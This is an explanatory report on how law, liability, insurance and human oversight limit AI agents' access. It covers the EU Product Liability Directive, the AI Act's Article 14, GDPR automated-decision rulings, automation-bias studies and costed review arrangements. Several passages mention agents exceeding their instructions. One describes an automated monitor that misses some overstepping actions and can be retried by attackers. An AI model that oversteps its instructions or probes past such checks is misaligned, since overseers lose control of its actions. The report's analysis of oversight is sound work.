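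Driverless cars make millions of similar trips, so a fleet can beat the benchmark set by human drivers within a few years. Each new district provides a lot of data while adding only a little risk, and the DMV can withdraw permission to operate there. The benchmark for airliners is so demanding that no fleet could fly enough hours to show that it meets it, so regulators extend software's access one function at a time. They start with functions that a person supervises or that act when the aircraft would otherwise crash.

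An opponent chooses the conditions in which a weapon must work. An autonomous drone may identify every tank correctly on a test range but fail when the enemy covers its tanks with painted plywood, just as an invoice agent that handles honest invoices well may pay a forged one. Evidence from one war also goes out of date as tactics change. Such evidence can more easily justify a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, where few other objects move that fast, than a drone that looks for soldiers in a town.

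No track record could justify automated nuclear launch, because nobody can run a realistic trial and even one error would be unacceptable. The promises about nuclear weapons reserve launch for a person regardless of error rates, just as India's statute reserves driving for a person. India's parliament would have to amend its law in public before a driverless taxi could carry anyone, but a government could automate part of its nuclear command in secret.

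## How do liability and insurance limit access?

Even where the law lets an AI agent use an interface, a company may refuse to connect the agent because it expects to pay for the agent's mistakes. How much this restrains the company depends on how liability law divides the loss. The developer that built the agent or its model, the operator that connected it to the interface, and a separate user who gave it the task may each have to pay some or all of the loss. The victim bears whatever they don't pay.

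### Who pays under existing law

Negligence law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It treats a party as negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. This resembles the basic rule for granting access, except that it counts harm to other people in full. For every 10,000 invoices, the $2,000 cap costs $6,000 in lost savings and might require $15,000 of controls, but it lowers the expected loss by $38,400. A firm that paid its clients' invoices through an agent without such a cap would therefore struggle to defend leaving it out.

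Operators can't easily defend themselves by saying that an agent's behaviour surprised them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. They argue that an agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. US courts haven't settled whether software alone is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle before a trial. Where product liability applies, a victim claiming a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, whereas a manufacturing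 defect makes the maker liable however careful it was. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers easier to sue.

Agency law makes a person or company responsible for what others do on its behalf. An AI system is not a legal person and can't owe money, so courts look for the company behind it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. US law also lets software form contracts that no person has reviewed, so if a company's invoice agent renewed a subscription, the company would probably have to pay for it.

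| | Developer | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless testing, release or monitoring | Too much access or too few controls | Careless instructions, or ignoring warnings |
| Product liability | The main target | Liable if it sells the agent under its own brand or, in the EU, substantially modifies it and then supplies it or puts it into service | Rarely liable |
| Agency law | Liable if it performs a task on a customer's behalf | The main target | Liable for purchases the agent makes with the user's authority |

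*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applicants. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, the vendor, had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. If that theory succeeds at trial, agency law could make a vendor directly liable for decisions its customers hand over to its software.

### What the EU changes on 9 December 2026

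The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built the model. The model's developer can also be liable, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or EU representative. After the sale, manufacturers remain responsible for defects in the updates they control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They can't exclude this liability by contract.

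The directive makes AI cases easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant fails to do so. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that developers of opaque models will probably try.

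Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. The maker of a faulty controller that poisons a household's water would be liable, but the maker of an invoice agent that sends a company's money to a fraudster would not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an agent their login will bear any losses the agent causes. The directive doesn't cover such losses, so it gives developers much more reason to restrict agents that operate machines than agents that handle money.

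It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, lawmakers did not want to hamper research and innovation.

Member states have to write these rules into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills by June. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

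In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases that product liability doesn't cover. Incidents with AI agents in 2026 renewed calls for such a law. Jahangir (2026) discusses these calls with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about such a law.

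### Proposals and lawsuits in the United States

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would move developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act would shield developers from lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors, who use their tools, as long as the developers publish certain technical information. Congress has passed neither. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the main federal law specifically about AI is still the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

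Most of the law will therefore come from lawsuits. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is hard while the industry has few settled safety practices to compare a developer with. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks that allegedly involved its models, including the Hugging Face incident. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A ruling could help establish how much access a careful developer may give a model during a test.

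### When the decision-maker bears only part of the loss

The basic access rule assumed that the company would bear the whole loss. If it bears only a share *s*, it will grant access when

*gain per action > s × (probability of an error × loss from an error) + cost of controls per action*

Suppose a bookkeeping firm is deciding whether to let an AI agent pay invoices from its clients' accounts, and its contract makes the clients bear three-quarters of any loss. Without a cap, the agent saves the firm $3 per invoice and causes an expected loss of $4. The firm bears only $1 of this loss, so it gains $2 per invoice while its clients lose $3. It therefore grants access, even though it and its clients together lose $1 per invoice. It would refuse only if it had to bear more than three-quarters of the loss.

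A low share also weakens the firm's interest in controls. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 invoices a year, compared with having clerks pay them all:

| | Agent without a cap | Agent with a $2,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $1,600 |
| Cost of controls | $0 | $15,000 |
| Result for the firm and its clients together | –$10,000 | +$7,400 |
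| Result for the firm if it bears a quarter of the loss | +$20,000 | +$8,600 |

The capped agent is better overall, but the firm earns $11,400 more without the cap. The firm would prefer the cap only if it bore more than about 55% of the loss.

Clients who understand this can insist on a cap or move to another firm, but a stranger who gets hurt can't do either. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their care. The case for making the operator pay is stronger for the patient, because they had no chance to refuse.

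Too much liability can also block useful access. Suppose the firm needs an outside accountant to approve the capped agent. The accountant would earn $0.15 per invoice but have to cover the whole expected loss of $0.20. A sensible accountant would refuse, and the firm would lose the $3 saving. Physicians face a similar problem when automated renewals mostly benefit patients and a software company but the physician's name is on the prescription.

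Utah has promised not to discipline the physicians named on Doctronic's prescription renewals, which reduces this problem, although patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement makes Doctronic, which can improve the system, fully responsible for running it. The agreement also gives the named physicians less reason to worry about renewals they haven't read.

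### How the loss ends up with somebody else

Software vendors usually limit their liability by contract, often to the fees a customer paid over the past year. If an AI agent that pays invoices costs $10,000 a year and loses $600,000 in one night, its vendor would owe at most $10,000. Such limits are defensible because the customer decides how much the agent may pay and to whom. But only the vendor can correct a fault in the model, and paying less than 2% of the loss gives it little reason to do so quickly, apart from the fear of losing customers.

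A company can also cause more harm than it can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a startup with $2 million in assets runs an agent that could cause $200 million of damage. The startup can lose at most its assets, so it has the same incentives as a company that bears only 1% of the loss. Higher damages wouldn't change those incentives. The EU directive lets member states compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers from special funds but doesn't require it, and such funds don't give companies more reason to be careful.

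Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although accident investigators also criticised its safety culture and monitoring of drivers.

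Juries can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver, who had relied on Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, and dropped his phone. It assigned the other 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla contested.

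If a company can shift its liability onto a nominal supervisor, it has less reason to limit what its agent may do. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen complains that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies seek to avoid equal accountability. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for any harm. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber bears the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Utah has since asked Doctronic to clarify liability in its terms and conditions.

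### What insurers have stopped covering

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure outsiders or damage their property. Until recently, these policies rarely mentioned AI, so they covered losses involving AI by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage with insurers' unintended coverage of hacking losses 20 years ago, before they began to exclude those losses and sell separate cyber policies.

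In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI, meant for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists them:

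| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under product liability cover |

A lawyer told Jergler in July that more insurers had asked state regulators for permission to use these forms, but their actual use will become clear only as companies renew their policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most clients had not checked their cover. An exclusion makes the company bear the loss itself, so it can discourage access as effectively as a rule, but only if the company knows about it.

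The wording will cause disputes. Verisk's definition covers any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A language model that generates instructions for a water works to add too much chlorine clearly qualifies. A learned controller that only outputs a valve setting might also qualify, if a setting counts as a response. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

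Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But their policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. If an invoice agent misreads a bank account number and pays a stranger, a cyber policy may not pay because no hacker was involved. General liability insurance wouldn't normally pay either, because nobody suffered an injury or property damage.

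Insurers also worry about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about one claim a year and can cover it by charging each customer a little over $100. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the expected annual loss is still $1 million, but the insurer now faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events.

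### What insurers cover, and on what conditions

Specialist cover for AI is also growing. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL insure specific risks such as false outputs and poor performance. In Britain, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* contrasts British insurers that are writing AI cover into their policies with US insurers that remain focused on exclusions.

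Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI, and that the company says the policy holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. The policy may provide money to compensate an injured patient, but it can't set the legal standard. Courts decide whether Doctronic owes a patient anything, and an insurer will normally pay only up to the policy's limit and subject to its exclusions.

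Insurance can restrict access through its price. If the bookkeeping firm were fully liable and an insurer charged $5 per invoice for an uncapped agent but $0.30 for a capped one, the firm would install the cap. If the insurer instead charged $2 for either because it couldn't tell them apart, the firm would earn $1 per invoice without the cap and have no reason to spend $15,000 on controls. To price by access, insurers need data on how often agents fail, but they have few past claims to learn from.

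Insurers can also set conditions directly. Medical Protection is a mutual organisation that defends doctors and dentists against claims. Its *New policy* (2025) excludes fully autonomous AI, which it defines as AI used without a clinician's oversight or final decision. Members may use AI only within their own specialty, and a member who operates a robot must be in the same place as the patient. A doctor with this cover who let an AI system renew prescriptions alone would face any resulting claim without Medical Protection's help, which is enough for most members to avoid the practice even if no regulator forbids it.

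The startup AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a standard for their security and reliability. Companies can run uninsured agents unless a law, lender or customer requires cover, and startups with few assets have the least reason to buy it voluntarily. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, therefore overstates insurers' influence by arguing that companies can't deploy an agent that nobody will insure.

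### Liability or regulation?

Supporters of liability argue that it restricts access more accurately than regulation can. A regulator setting a payment cap for every company would need to know each one's error rate, savings and controls. A company that expects to pay for its mistakes can work out its own cap and raise it when the agent improves. Liability also applies to new uses before any legislature has considered them. Herbosch concludes that AI agents require refinements to liability law rather than a new system, because courts have handled similar problems before, such as uncertainty over whether a treatment harmed a patient.

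The courts are slow, however. Moffatt waited about 15 months for a decision on a small discount. The Workday case began in February 2023, but the court did not allow the claim against the vendor as an agent to proceed until July 2024. By comparison, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Parties can settle and insurers can adjust premiums faster than courts issue judgments, but both have to predict what a court would decide.

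Proving causation is another obstacle, particularly if the operator kept no record of what the agent read and did. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside a model. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. That inference works for obvious malfunctions but not for a prescription renewal that may have worsened an illness the patient already had. Even when the cause is clear, few people will sue over a loss as small as $50.

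Catastrophic losses are the most serious objection, because no developer could pay for a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should use punitive damages to charge developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. If an agent caused $1 million of damage in a way that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, the developer would pay the $1 million plus $100 million for the risk. This would restore the incentive if a smaller accident came first and the court could estimate the odds. But US courts generally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, compared with 100 times in this example.

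Liability works better for AI agents that pay invoices than for those that control a power grid. A wrong payment has a known cost and a clear victim, and a company can usually cover the loss. A blackout can harm millions of people, many of whom would never recover their losses, so regulators have good reason to restrict access to the grid in advance.

Regulation and liability can also support each other. Regulators can require companies to carry insurance so that more victims can be compensated. In the EU, a company that initiates payments from its customers' bank accounts must have professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. Safety rules can make lawsuits easier too. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If a regulator required a certain limit on a machine's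 controls and the maker left it out, an injured person would not have to explain how the model inside the machine had failed.

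## Does requiring a person's approval make access safe?

Many rules let an AI system use an interface only if a person oversees it. Two EU laws state this condition in general terms. Article 14 of the AI Act will cover AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers automated decisions about individuals. Both rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes, but experiments show that people often miss them.

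### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the areas that the annex covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

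For critical infrastructure, the class includes safety components in road traffic, important digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples:

| What the AI system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Measures pressure in a drinking water network | High-risk |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | High-risk |
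| Detects anomalies on the power grid to support decisions on load or shutdowns | High-risk |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | Not high-risk |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | Not high-risk |

The two grid examples are hard to tell apart, because in both the software reads data and a person decides what to do. The Commission exempts the outage warning partly because the system doesn't act by itself. Yet according to Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the same draft guidelines, so the exemption must depend on the grid's other precautions. A utility could plausibly classify the same software either way.

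Write access doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk either. The pressure sensor is high-risk even though it changes nothing, while a controller that adjusts a data centre's cooling only to save energy probably isn't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system meant solely for optimisation or automation has no safety function.

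The amendment also postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Machinery will follow its own law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to it by August 2028.

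The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
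- stop the system safely

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. Depending on the risk, it may be enough for someone to watch a screen and be able to press a stop button. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a camera feed. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for the police and border control.

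### How well the Act fits AI agents

Lawmakers drafted the Act around systems with one stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not cover an agent sold only for that. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. Two agents that pay the same invoices could therefore fall into different classes because their providers market them differently.

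Under the draft guidelines, regulators will assess linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company can't escape the rules by dividing the work among them. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that people rarely have over agents. A person can't follow actions in real time if several agents work faster than anyone can read. An automatic shut-off needs a trigger that somebody anticipated. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Close supervision also removes much of the reason to use an agent.

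They also find a gap between the duties of the provider, which must build in or specify the means of oversight, and those of the company that uses the system. The Act requires the company to assign competent people and to monitor the system, but in their view it does not clearly require the company to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. A regulator might disagree, since companies must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe those measures. Even so, if a company gave a trained employee a stop button and 50 agents to watch, it would be hard to show that the company had broken the law.

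### When a human role is real

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Britain loosened its version in 2025 and now allows most such decisions with similar safeguards.

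The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies may try to avoid the rule by adding a person who changes nothing. Courts have had to decide when that works. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a low score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation could count as an automated decision if the clerk who receives it nearly always follows it.

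The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers when it ruled in April 2023 on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software flagged the drivers, and Uber said that two employees from its risk team then reviewed each case. The court treated three of the closures as fully automated because Uber could not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. It accepted the fourth closure because Uber had interviewed that driver first. In October, the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

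The Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million in 2026. It found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement, and had permanently closed some accounts over ratings, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber disputes this, saying that it never automated permanent closures and that suspensions were usually short. It considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber* reports.

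The Amsterdam ruling sets a useful test because a company has to show what its reviewers did, not just that its process includes a review. But Article 22 protects only individuals, and only from decisions that significantly affect them, so it does not cover an agent that sends a company's money to the wrong supplier. The test is also only whether the reviewer took a real part in the decision, and a conscientious reviewer can do that and still miss the error.

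### How often reviewers catch mistakes

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students perform a simulated flight task. All of them had gauges that were always correct, and half also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those who had only the gauges responded 97% of the time. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

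Experts are susceptible too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

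Even the most experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on the answer. They may take more care at work, but they have less time there.

Mistakes are usually rarer in practice than in experiments, which makes them harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Frequent prompts cause a related problem. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who has dismissed 50 irrelevant alerts is likely to give the next one little thought.

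People can still improve results. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer's changes are therefore more likely to do harm as models improve, unless the reviewer has information the model lacks.

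The size of these effects in power stations or cockpits is less clear. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that studies most often measure users' feelings, such as how much they trust a system. Those measures don't show how many errors users catch.

Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness helps only partly. In later flight experiments, Skitka and colleagues found that training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events the computer had missed. Adding a second crew member didn't help, which casts doubt on the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. Telling people that they would have to justify their performance did reduce errors.

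### What users of coding agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or edits a file, but users can turn these prompts off. In its 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

The same users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. That method is plausible for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers, because an interruption comes after the money has gone. People who dislike the agent also probably stop using it before their 750th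 session, so the figures partly reflect who stays.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users who keep approval prompts on approve 93% of them. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To judge how careful reviewers are, an operator has to look at how they handled the few requests that deserved a refusal.

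### What 10,000 approvals cost and catch

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each request needs about 83 hours, or two working weeks. One harmful request takes effect if the reviewer catches 90% of them, and six do if the reviewer catches 40%, which is closer to the results when suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who approves all 10,000 requests without reading them still makes the right decision on 99.9% of them.

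Poor review can still be worth paying for. At $36 an hour, the 83 hours of review cost $3,000. If each harmful action would cause a $2,000 loss, even the weaker reviewer prevents $8,000 in losses. If each would cause a $500 loss, that reviewer prevents only $2,000, less than the review costs.

The company could spend the time better by concentrating on irreversible requests. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 requests are irreversible, close to the 0.8% in Anthropic's sample, and that these include four of the 10 harmful ones. A person could spend five minutes on each in a little over eight hours. Harmful requests would also be much more common among them, at 4 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, which should make them easier to spot.

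Automated checks can cover the rest. In Anthropic's check for Claude Code, a second model examines each risky action and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. The second model doesn't see the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither can influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

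The table applies these rates to the 10,000 requests. It assumes that a person with five minutes per request catches 90% of the harmful ones, and that a person reviews every request the automated check flags.

| Arrangement | Person's time | Irreversible harmful actions that take effect | Reversible ones that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, catching 90% | 83 hours | 0.4 | 0.6 |
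| Approve everything, catching 40% | 83 hours | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Approve only irreversible actions | 8 hours | 0.4 | 6 |
| Check a random 5% afterwards | 4 hours | 4 | 6 |
| Automated check, with a person for flagged actions | 4 hours | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A person for irreversible actions, automated check for the rest | 12 hours | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The last arrangement lets through no more irreversible harm than a reviewer who checked every action without tiring, and it takes about a seventh of the time. It depends on sorting the actions correctly, and someone still has to notice and undo the reversible mistakes. An automated check may also miss the same problems the agent misses, particularly if both run on similar models, and an attacker can keep trying until a request gets through.

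Checking a sample afterwards is much better at finding repeated errors than one-off errors, which it will usually miss, but it stops neither. If an agent misreads 300 invoices from the same supplier, a 5% sample will contain about 15 of them. Utah uses samples in the later stages of its prescription pilots, where they could reveal a pattern of bad renewals but would probably miss a single dangerous one.

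A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides good evidence for directing people's attention toward the highest risks instead of spreading it evenly. The trial included more than 105,000 women. In one group, AI sorted mammograms by risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest scans while one read the others. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in the AI-supported group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do.

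Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it should measure how many harmful requests its reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways to test compliance with the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that a reviewer exists and has been trained, but a reviewer who catches 40% of harmful requests would pass it just as one who catches 90% would.

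A company could measure how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by mixing 100 of them into the 10,000 and blocking them from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them. Airports test their security staff similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The experiment would add only 50 minutes of work and measure the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It would also keep reviewers more alert, because they should refuse about one in every 90 requests.

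### Where a person should decide anyway

A catch rate makes sense only if a decision can be right or wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No test set can show which family should get the assistance, because that depends on how much weight each aim gets. In a democracy, an official whom voters or a court can hold to account should make that choice.

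A person can also hear things that the data leave out. When software flags a driver for fraud, the driver may have an innocent explanation to give in an interview. An agent could conduct the interview too, perhaps more patiently. But someone about to lose their income has good reason to want a decision from a person who can make exceptions and will be held accountable for the decision.

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for errors onto frontline staff. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its form of oversight works. This is a sound condition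 for decisions about benefits, policing or dismissals, where the people affected can't choose another decision-maker.

It would also make human judgement take more staff time than many organisations assume. A caseworker who spends five minutes on each of 10,000 files needs 833 hours, and five minutes is short for a decision about somebody's home. An agency that allows 30 seconds has in practice left the decision to the software, and after the SCHUFA ruling a court may well treat the decision as automated.

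## How much work do these limits keep from being automated?

No study has measured how much work limits on access keep from being automated. To do so, a researcher would have to compare the work AI does now with the work it would do if a regulator or company lifted one limit and nothing else changed. In several 2026 studies, researchers instead asked language models to rate long lists of tasks, and the results depend heavily on what they told the models to assume.

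All of them take their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that divides about 900 occupations into some 19,000 tasks, such as preparing tax returns for small businesses.

### What an agent could take over

For the Agent Delegability Index, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate 18,796 tasks. The models judged what AI agents available in October 2026 could technically do without a robot body, and put each task at one of four levels:

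| Level | What an agent can do | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing substantial | 25.9% |
| 1 | Help a person who does the task | 24.1% |
| 2 | Do substantial parts alone, while a person does or checks something essential | 47.6% |
| 3 | Do the whole task, given only the goal and access | 2.4% |

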